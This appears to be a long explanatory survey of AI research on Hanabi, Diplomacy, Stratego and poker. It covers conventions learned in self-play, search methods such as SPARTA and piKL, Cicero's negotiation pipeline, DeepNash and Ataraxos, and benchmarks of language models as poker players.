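The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or rank and pointing out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card or successfully playing a 5 restores one. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that cannot be added to a stack.

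The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, or zero if it loses all its lives. Some shuffles make 25 impossible. Not all testers apply the zero rule. When Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, they let a team keep the points it had when it lost its last life, which raises scores. They say experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

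*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) made the game a standard test for AI and set two tasks. One is self-play, in which the team can agree on everything beforehand. The other is play with unknown partners after only a few games together.

### How self-play produces a private code

Eight tokens are too few to describe every card, so good teams read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, they may agree to name a card's colour only when the card is safe to play. Reinforcement learning can discover such conventions by trial and error, but this is difficult because an agent must sometimes act at random to find better moves, and a random hint conveys nothing beyond its literal content.

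Suppose Alice gives a particular hint only in a situation that Bob considers 1% likely. During training, a tenth of the time she instead picks one of 20 actions at random. The hint then appears with probability 0.905 in that situation and 0.005 in every other. When Bob sees it, he can be only 65% sure that the situation holds, whereas he would be certain without the random moves.

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) describes a simple way for agents to explore during training without hiding their intended actions from teammates. Each agent sends its teammates the action it would have chosen without exploring, while the game carries out the exploratory one. The teammates learn to interpret the intended action. After training, exploration stops and the two actions are the same, so the agents no longer need the extra channel. The best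 two-player network from 13 training runs of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) averaged 24.08 points and scored perfectly in 56% of games.

These high scores depend on the partner knowing what each signal means. Chance events early in training determine those meanings. Twelve separately trained SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another.

Part of the arbitrariness comes from symmetry. The rules treat all five colours alike, so one pair of agents may use red for a signal that another pair sends with blue. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) relabelled the colours at random for each player during training, so that no convention could depend on a particular colour. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay one point and the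 tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, so they do better by choosing the tenth, the only lever they can tell apart from the rest.

### Search in a cooperative game

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents SPARTA, a method that adds search to any strategy the team has agreed on, called the blueprint. In the simpler version, only one player searches. That player tracks the probability of each hand they could be holding, using the blueprint to work out what each teammate's action implies. Before moving, the player simulates many games for each legal action, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards, and takes the action with the highest average score.

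If a second player searched independently, the method would fail because each would interpret the other's moves as blueprint moves when they were not. In the multi-agent version, the teammates therefore repeat the searcher's whole computation, with the same random numbers, for every hand the searcher might hold. In a two-player game there can be nearly ten million such hands, so the players postpone this work until later hints and plays have reduced the number.

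| Two-player blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, written by hand | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD, the best network | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With one player searching, the hand-written program SmartBot did better than the best trained network without search. When both players searched, SAD's share of perfect games rose from 56% to 75.5%. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best humans might manage 60 to 70%, although no reliable statistics exist. A game with SmartBot took about two core-hours when one player searched and up to 90 when both did.

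Lerer and colleagues also proved that SPARTA cannot lower the expected score by more than 2TΔ|A|/√N, where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulated games per move. This guarantee is of little practical use. For 60 turns, a score range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 600 points, so the evidence that search helps comes from the measured scores.

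### Off-Belief Learning

SPARTA makes a team better at using its own code but does nothing for a stranger who does not know it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, addressed that problem by controlling what agents may infer from one another's actions. An agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that some fixed policy π₀ chose all past actions and that π₁ will choose all future ones. The value of action a, for a player who has seen the history hᵢ, is

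Q(a | hᵢ) = Σ_h B₀(h | hᵢ) × [R(h, a) + V₁(h′)],

where h runs over the full histories that the player cannot rule out and B₀ gives their probabilities if everyone has followed π₀. R is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected future reward under π₁ from the next history h′, averaged over what might happen next.

If π₀ is random, the agent takes past hints literally. When a teammate calls a card green, the agent infers only that the card is green. It still expects sensible play from now on, so it learns to give hints that are useful when taken literally. An agent trained to play well with a random partner would not learn to do this, because that partner would ignore its hints.

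Hu and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and score 10 with themselves. With separately trained partners, they score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, because training runs differ in which animal the light stands for. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning give up the 5 points to let Bob see the animal, and score 5 with every partner.

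The method can be repeated, with each level's policy serving as π₀ for the next. At level 2, agents assume that their partners' past actions were sensible, and conventions then develop in a predictable order. In theory, each level has a single solution, so separate training runs should reach the same one. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained copies | With an imitation of human players |
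|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score suggests that literal hints alone are worth about 21 points and that conventions add only the last three or four. Level 4 loses almost nothing when paired with separately trained copies, but it does not play well with every partner. It scored 21.78 with an agent that signals mainly through colours, but only 14.46 with one that signals through ranks, which is lower than level 2 scored with that agent. The partner in the last column is a neural network that imitates games from an online platform, so that column is only indirect evidence about play with people.

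### R3D2, a trained agent that reads text

Each of these agents' networks could also play only with the number of players it had trained for. The usual encoding of a Hanabi position is a long string of bits whose layout changes when a player joins. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a written description, which grows by a few lines for each extra player. Its agent, R3D2, passes the description and each possible action, such as "reveal blue 2", through small language models and combines the two results into a value for that action. This lets it handle any number of possible actions.

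R3D2 learned by ordinary self-play, but in two-player games it scored about as well with separately trained copies as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest this is because it reads the game as text, and positions that differ only in their colours read almost identically. Agents trained for one number of players also worked with agents trained for another. A version that kept the text descriptions but used the old fixed list of actions transferred less well. With the same training budget, a version trained on all team sizes together was competitive with versions trained on a single size.

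R3D2 gives up some peak strength. Ramesh and colleagues report self-play scores of 20 or more with two to four players and about 18 with five, well below SAD's. Although it reads text, R3D2 is still a specialist because it learned Hanabi by training on the game.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one great power and compete for 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations, after which all players write orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold, move or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region normally fails without support. Players often need that support from another power, but promises are not binding. In the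 "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must infer each other's intentions from orders alone.

In Diplomacy, a player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine. Early neural programs learned which orders people choose. *No-Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a network trained to imitate more than 150,000 human games. It beat the rule-based programs of the time.

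Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, used imitation to make search manageable. Their program, SearchBot, takes a short list of likely orders for every power from an imitation network. It treats the current turn as a small game in which each power picks from its list, and runs regret matching on that game. It estimates the value of each combination of orders by playing a few turns ahead with the imitation network and evaluating the resulting position. Regret matching is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players, but it worked well in practice. In anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, SearchBot ranked 23rd among 1,128 players.

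In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) next trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, however, it settled on a style of play that did not fit with that of agents trained on human data, and it did badly when the other players were such agents. The codes that agents developed in Hanabi caused the same problem.

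### piKL: searching without leaving human play behind

Imitation is compatible with people but copies their mistakes, while unrestricted search corrects the mistakes and drifts away from human conventions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL, a form of search that sets a price on the drift. Each player i maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ ρᵢ),

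where uᵢ is the expected score when player i follows πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The anchor ρᵢ is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/ρᵢ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are equal and grows as πᵢ favours actions that people seldom choose. If action a has expected score Q(a), the best policy is

πᵢ(a) ∝ ρᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

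For example, suppose people choose order A 80% of the time and order B 20%, but B has an expected score of 0.4 and A only 0.3. With λ = 1, the search chooses B 22% of the time, barely more than people do. It chooses B 40% of the time with λ = 0.1, and over 99.9% with λ = 0.01. The search therefore stays close to human play unless another order scores enough better to outweigh the penalty. It updates every player's policy in this way over many rounds, with each policy responding to the average of the others so far.

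The same approach works in Hanabi. Adding piKL to SPARTA, with a network trained to imitate human players as both blueprint and anchor, greatly raised the self-play score. The combination predicted human moves at least as accurately as the imitation network did.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used piKL inside self-play training. Its program, Diplodocus, draws λ from a range of values to allow for opponents who stay closer to or further from typical human play. Two versions entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

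### Cicero

Cicero plays the full game, with conversation. Meta's Diplomacy team described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Its language model does not choose the orders. Each turn proceeds as follows:

1. A model trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversations and predicts every player's orders.
2. A planner runs piKL with these predictions as anchors, and estimates the value of positions with a network trained by self-play. It can conclude that a player will break a promise if doing so pays well enough.
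3. For each conversation the planner produces an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero now plans to give and the orders it would like the other player to give.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages that fit the intent, the conversation and the board.
5. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the intent, or would damage Cicero's position, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

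Cicero repeats the process as it sends and receives messages, so a good argument from another player can change its plans. Teaching the language model to follow intents was hard because human messages come without a record of what the writer was planning. The team used another model to infer the likely orders behind each message, then trained the language model on the labelled messages. The intents describe what Cicero plans at the time, so its messages are not intended to deceive, but it can later change its plans and break an agreement.

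In 2022, Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online Diplomacy league against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equal. The team reported an average of 12.4% for Cicero's opponents, which is just the remaining points divided by six. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It played at the level of a strong human, but these results do not prove that it was better than the best players. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably favored Cicero because it could read and plan quickly.

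The league result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from planning and how much from conversation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, totalling over 200 player-hours, and converted the messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and the researchers concluded that it won through strategy. Diplodocus supports this conclusion, since it came first in its tournament without exchanging messages. Conversation still helped Cicero predict what other players would do.

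### Stratego: DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both reveal their ranks and the lower-ranking one usually leaves the board. Players therefore bluff with weak pieces and hide the ranks of strong ones for as long as they can.

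DeepStack and ReBeL reasoned about every hand that either player might hold, which is impossible with the 10³³ arrangements in Stratego. DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning*, played without search. It learned through self-play, but ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies when information is hidden, as the regret-matching learner did in the rock-paper-scissors variant. CFR solves this by averaging all its past strategies, but averaging thousands of neural networks is awkward. DeepNash instead penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes learning settle at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and each repetition moves closer to an equilibrium.

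DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this record overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, which they could have probed for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

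### Ataraxos

The program by Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos, combines self-play with search. Its training builds on a rule called magnetic mirror descent, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write as

πₜ₊₁ = argmax_π { E[q(a)] − α × D(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) × D(π ‖ πₜ) },

where q(a) is the value of action a under the current strategies and the expectation is over actions drawn from π. The first two terms have the same form as piKL's objective, but ρ has a different job. In Diplomacy it keeps play close to human habits. In Ataraxos's network for moves, ρ picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it, so the penalty keeps play unpredictable and damps the cycles. The last term limits how far one update can go. Ataraxos starts with a strong penalty and large updates and reduces both as training proceeds.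 When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos searches with the help of a second network, trained on the finished program's games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws possible arrangements from this network, simulates up to 40 moves of play after each candidate move, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It then makes one more update of the kind used in training, for the current decision only. It never lists all the arrangements, so the amount of computation does not grow with their number. A move takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

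Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls Niemeijer the best Stratego player ever. The series took three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to study the program, which he knew would not adapt to him. If the games were independent, equal players would produce a record this lopsided less than once in 3,000 series. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

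| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, 4 more for 4 days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | no | yes |

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepNash, relying partly on what one of its developers remembered. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs. Niemeijer beat one program and lost heavily to the other, which leaves little doubt that the second is stronger.

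### What search added, and where a hand-made code still wins

Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating in Stratego from 2095 to 2218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search. Without the penalty for straying from the trained network, the same search lowered the rating to 1733, because it exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents did not share. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone scored 55% in 50 games against Niemeijer, and the full program scored 67% in another 50. The difference favors search but could be due to chance in series this short. The network alone had already beaten three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each, so most of the program's strength came from the network.

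Sokota and colleagues applied the same design to Hanabi, where every player can search.

| Average Hanabi score | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained networks of 2019 | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| The same, with one player using SPARTA | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| Ataraxos | 24.65 | 24.86 | 24.85 | 24.41 |
| Hand-written "hat-guessing" code with SPARTA | – | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

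They describe Ataraxos as the new state of the art for every team size, but that is true only among learned programs. The hat-guessing programs in the last row, with scores from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022), do better with four and five players. These programs use a method from logic puzzles. Every hand has a number that stands for a recommended action. The player giving a hint adds up the numbers of all the teammates' hands, divides by a fixed number, and signals the remainder through the choice of hint. Each teammate can see every hand in the sum except their own, so they can work out their own number, and one hint gives every teammate a recommended action. No reinforcement learner has yet matched this code in the larger games. The code is also the purest example of a private convention, and it is useless with a partner who has not learned it.

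### Do specialists need special algorithms?

Ataraxos learned with methods close to ordinary policy-gradient algorithms, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Researchers had long assumed that these algorithms fail when information is hidden and that neural networks need procedures derived from game theory instead. Rudolph and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Ataraxos, tested this assumption in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

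Neural methods had been difficult to evaluate because researchers mostly computed exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, where a network can nearly memorise the right play, and relied on matches in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that quickly computes exact exploitability in five larger games: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, but each calculation takes under two minutes on an ordinary computer.

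"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compared three general policy-gradient methods with four designed for games. The general methods were PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is widely used across reinforcement learning, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The specialised methods were NFSP, which learns to beat the average of its past strategies; PSRO, which builds up a pool of strategies that beat earlier mixtures; ESCHER, a neural form of CFR; and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. To give every method the same chance to find good settings, the study tried 50 random configurations of each in each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

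No specialised method outperformed the general ones, in exploitability or in direct matches. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to the general methods or matched them, while PSRO was mostly uncompetitive and ESCHER was never competitive. The three general methods performed about equally well. Samuel Sokota, who worked on both projects, said in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had not previously done the engineering needed to evaluate the algorithms rigorously.

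The general methods did need a larger reward for randomness than is usual in single-player problems. Rudolph and colleagues used the setting that had worked for magnetic mirror descent. Earlier researchers who tried PPO with standard settings may have seen it fail only because this reward was too small. The game-theoretic approach can therefore be simplified, because a learner that keeps its play sufficiently random and changes it in small steps does not need to compute best responses or counterfactual regrets.

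The study is limited because four of its five games are similar and training stopped after ten million steps, while the methods were still improving. The study also did not test dozens of variants of the specialised algorithms, and none of the seven methods used search during play. Its results don't count against CFR in games small enough for a program to store whole in a table. Rudolph and colleagues used a form of CFR to compute the near-equilibrium strategies that served as reference opponents.

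Within those limits, the results indicate that a specialist's strength comes mainly from practice at the game. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego against itself, and each one adjusted how likely it was to bluff, attack or wait. Search then improved a strategy that was already strong. Diplomacy is the exception, because DORA learned to play differently from people by practicing against copies of itself, and the successful programs also needed to train on human games.

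## 2023–2025: The first tests of language models as players

A general language model has not practised poker as a specialist program has, but its training data includes a great deal of writing about the game. Gupta (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?*, pointed out that the internet is full of lessons, charts of recommended plays and forum arguments about particular hands. Gupta expected training on that text to give models knowledge of the game, but did not assume they would play well.

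Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, noted that programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL learn each game from scratch, and asked whether GPT-4 could play from the rules alone. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, in *PokerBench*, saw language models as possible replacements for solvers, the programs that compute near-equilibrium play for a given position. Solvers can be slow and do not take advantage of weak opponents, whereas a language model might answer at once, adapt to the other player and explain its choice.

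### Opening hands

Gupta tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on a single decision in nine-player no-limit hold'em. Everyone before the model has folded, and it must fold, raise or "limp", which means only matching the big blind. The 169 kinds of starting hand and eight positions at the table make 1,352 questions. Gupta asked ChatGPT each question ten times and GPT-4 five times, took the most common answer, and compared the results with published charts of near-equilibrium play.

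Both models got the basics right. ChatGPT always raised with two aces and always folded a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand. It also played more hands in later positions, as good players do because fewer opponents are left to act. But it played too few hands overall and limped with some that it should have folded or raised. GPT-4 never limped and raised too often. On the button, the last position before the blinds, the charts recommend raising about half of all hands. GPT-4 raised 90% of hands there when Gupta told it to play the game-theoretically optimal strategy, an instruction that had made it more aggressive.

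ChatGPT played sensibly when Gupta's prompt listed the higher card first, as poker charts do, but erratically when it listed the lower card first, even folding an ace and queen of the same suit. This suggests that ChatGPT relied partly on familiar strings of text.

Later tests contradicted Gupta's description of GPT-4 as a "maniac" who raises with almost anything. In a two-player match that Zhuang and colleagues ran, it raised too few hands before the flop (the first three shared cards). Later work still supports the broader finding that language models play starting hands with the wrong frequencies. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 still raised and folded at the wrong rates and re-raised only with its very best hands, so an opponent could easily guess what it held.

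### Suspicion-Agent in Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck of two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player holds one card, and one shared card appears during the hand. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither player has a match, the higher card wins. In the version that Guo and colleagues used, a player wins or loses between 1 and 14 chips per game.

The Suspicion-Agent scaffold prompted GPT-4 to turn the game state into text, review earlier games for patterns in the opponent's play, and estimate the probability of each card the opponent might hold. GPT-4 then proposed several plans and estimated how often each would win. The scaffold also prompted GPT-4 to consider what the opponent would infer from GPT-4's bets. After each game, the model saw the opponent's card.

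Guo and colleagues had language models play 100 games, using the Suspicion-Agent scaffold, against each of four trained programs: NFSP and DMC, which learn through self-play; DQN, a general reinforcement-learning method; and CFR+, which approximates an equilibrium. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and without the scaffold. The table gives the chips each language model won or lost over 100 games.

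| Language model | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with Suspicion-Agent | +3 | −200 | +49 | −126 |
| GPT-4 with Suspicion-Agent | +142 | +45 | +24 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 might outperform trained programs, but not equilibrium methods. Only its 142-chip win over NFSP looks large enough to trust, because if a typical game moves three chips, luck alone will shift a 100-game total by about 30. However, the researchers reported that this version of NFSP always called and never folded, which a properly trained program would not do.

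The losses to CFR+ in Leduc are also hard to interpret, because the best possible average result against an equilibrium strategy is zero, and a loss of 8 chips in 100 games is indistinguishable from that. The newer models didn't overturn the finding that CFR+ wins, but the margin is too uncertain to be good evidence of their skill. The gap was clearer in limit hold'em, where all eight language models that Dai and colleagues tested lost to DeepCFR, a neural version of CFR, by 57.5 to 323.5 chips.

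The scaffold probably helped. Without the steps for modelling the opponent, GPT-4 lost 89 chips to CFR+ and 72 to DMC.

### GTBench: hidden information or weaker opposition?

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, tried language models on ten small games. Four of them, Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim, involve no chance and hide nothing. The other six were Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, a blind auction, a negotiation, the dice game Pig and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The main opponent was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before it moves, in this case 1,000 per decision. Each pair played 50 matches, and each side started half of them. The score was

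(S − S′) / (S + S′),

where S and S′ are the totals for the model and its opponent. In a game with a winner and a loser, a win adds 1 to the total and a draw adds 0.5.

In the four open games, every model scored about −1, meaning it lost almost every match. In most of the other games, the models scored close to zero, and GPT-4 finished ahead at Kuhn poker. The exception was Liar's Dice, where scores were near −1, which Duan and colleagues attributed to the small role of chance in the two-player version.

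The opponent explains much of why language models did better when information was hidden. Tree search plays small board games almost perfectly, but in a game such as Kuhn poker, a search over single moves does not find the right mixture of them. The test was also too short, because the score has a standard error of about 0.14 over 50 matches, while quite serious errors in Kuhn poker lose only a small fraction of a chip per hand. The score also counts wins instead of chips, so a player gains nothing by folding a bad hand to limit its losses.

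Testing the same model against a stronger opponent overturned the favorable reading. In the 2026 test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

Duan and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. GPT-4 averaged 0.13 against GPT-3.5 with or without it, and CodeLlama, a smaller model trained on code, fell from −0.01 to −0.09. When the researchers examined 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand, the most common error, at 45%, was a sensible plan followed by a move that did not carry it out. The finding about reasoning has not held up, since the three best language models in the later test by Provost and colleagues were all set to reason at length.

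### PokerBench: 11,000 solved positions

Zhuang and colleagues assembled *PokerBench* (2025) to compare models without playing long matches. It contains 1,000 positions from before the flop and 10,000 from after it, all from six-player no-limit hold'em, with answers from solvers. They kept only positions in which the solver chose one action more than half the time, and balanced the set so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising each made up a quarter of the answers. Without this balancing, a model that always folded would have scored close to 90%.

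They then fine-tuned three small models, training them further on 110,000 other solved positions. Models without this training got five worked examples in the prompt instead.

| Model | Correct action | Correct action and bet size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 51.8% |
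| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 78.3% |

Fine-tuning doubled the action score of Llama 3 8B, taking it well past GPT-4, and also improved its play. Zhuang and colleagues saved copies of the model at three stages of training and had them play one another for 50,000 hands per pairing. The final copy beat the middle one by 25 bb/100 and the earliest by 51, and the middle copy beat the earliest by 35. With the usual standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, each result has a standard error of about 6 bb/100, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three.

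The final copy of Llama then played 1,000 hands against GPT-4 and lost 22 bb/100. The standard error for a match that short is about 41 bb/100, so the result does not establish that GPT-4 was the better player. The hand records show more specific weaknesses in Llama's play. GPT-4 often made a "donk bet", in which a player who only called before the flop bets first into the player who raised. Equilibrium play seldom includes this bet, so the training positions contained few examples of it, and Llama responded badly. GPT-4 made the bet in 15 hands and won all 15. Llama was also too passive after the flop, betting or raising 0.31 times per betting round compared with GPT-4's 0.82.

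Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-4's score. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju tested seven of them on the same positions without worked examples. GPT-5 mini chose the correct action 59.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 59.3%, and the rest did worse. But none of the seven was a leading model. GPT-5 mini is rated 230 Elo points below GPT-6 Astra in the heads-up hold'em ranking of *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), so Sattiraju's results don't establish how the strongest models would score.

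### Why good decisions can go with lost matches

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests measure different things. The solved positions measure how closely a model's choices match equilibrium play, while a match measures how well its whole strategy does against one particular opponent. A model can do well on the solved positions and badly in a match.

One limitation is that solved positions don't cover every situation a model can face in a game. They normally arise from sensible play by both sides, but a real opponent can lead the game into other positions, as GPT-4 did with its donk bets. A model's own mistakes can also take it into situations that the test leaves out.

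Scoring against a single correct action also ignores mixed strategies. In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the Queen should call a bet one time in three. A test that accepts only the most frequent action would give full marks to a player who always folded the Queen to a bet. An opponent who noticed could bet every Jack, and the second player would lose 1/9 of a chip per hand on average, instead of winning 1/18 as at equilibrium.

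Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, as Sattiraju notes. Suppose one model errs in 20 decisions out of 100 and loses a tenth of a big blind each time, while another errs in five and loses five big blinds each time. The second model is more accurate but loses 25 big blinds in total, compared with two for the first. Average accuracy can also hide a model's overuse of one action. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model in Sattiraju's test, did best of all the models when the right answer was to call, because it called almost indiscriminately, and did worst on every other kind of position.

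A poor strategy can beat a better one. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a player who always chooses rock against one who chooses rock or scissors with equal probability. The second player is closer to the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors but can never win a round.

Playing a complete poker hand requires getting many small steps right in a row. For the 2025 Silver Bulletin article *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, the statistician and poker player Nate Silver asked OpenAI's o3 to simulate one hand among eight players. The shared cards were two Queens, two 4s and a 5. A player with two 9s had the best hand, but o3 split the pot between two players who each held an ace. It also miscounted the chips. When Silver asked only whether two 9s beat an ace and a 2 on that board, o3 answered correctly.

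Silver also had Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends more computation on each answer, play out eight hands. It did better but repeatedly miscounted the players' chips. Both trials required the model to act as dealer, scorekeeper and every player at once, whereas in most tests software does the dealing and counting. Newer models make such mistakes less often, but Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 still misread whether its own two cards shared a suit in about 2% of hands.

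### What the early tests left unsettled

The matches were short because the models were expensive to run. A game of Leduc with Suspicion-Agent took several minutes and cost nearly a dollar, and Zhuang and colleagues stopped their match with GPT-4 at 1,000 hands because of the cost. None of these matches used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The longest matches, between copies of Llama, compared a model only with earlier versions of itself.

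The tests in which language models did well used small games or weak opponents, and often both. A model that played competently in Leduc or Kuhn poker might still play badly in full no-limit hold'em, where it has to choose bet sizes and keep its play consistent over four betting rounds.

Most of the models also had little opportunity to reason. Gupta instructed them to give a decision without explanation, and Duan and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Some could reason before answering, including o3, o4-mini and two of the models in Sattiraju's test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the evidence on them consisted of Silver's simulated hands, 100 games by o4-mini against each of a few programs, and scores on single decisions. That is far too little to establish how much play improves with longer reasoning.

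## 2025–2026: Reasoning models against a near-optimal poker program

The early matches were too short, and most of the opponents too weak, to show how far language models were from expert poker. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues published a test that dealt with both problems. Fifteen language-model configurations, several of which could reason at length before acting, each played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The researchers scored the hands with AIVAT to remove much of the luck. All fifteen configurations lost, including GPT-4 by 136 big blinds per 100 hands and the best model, GPT-5.3, by 16.

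### The opponent and the company that sells it

GTO Wizard, which employs all four of the test's authors, sells subscriptions to poker training software that players use to look up near-equilibrium play. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature released that September that solves tournament decisions before the flop, for up to nine players, in seconds, when a single decision used to take about half an hour. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present its program as unbeatable.

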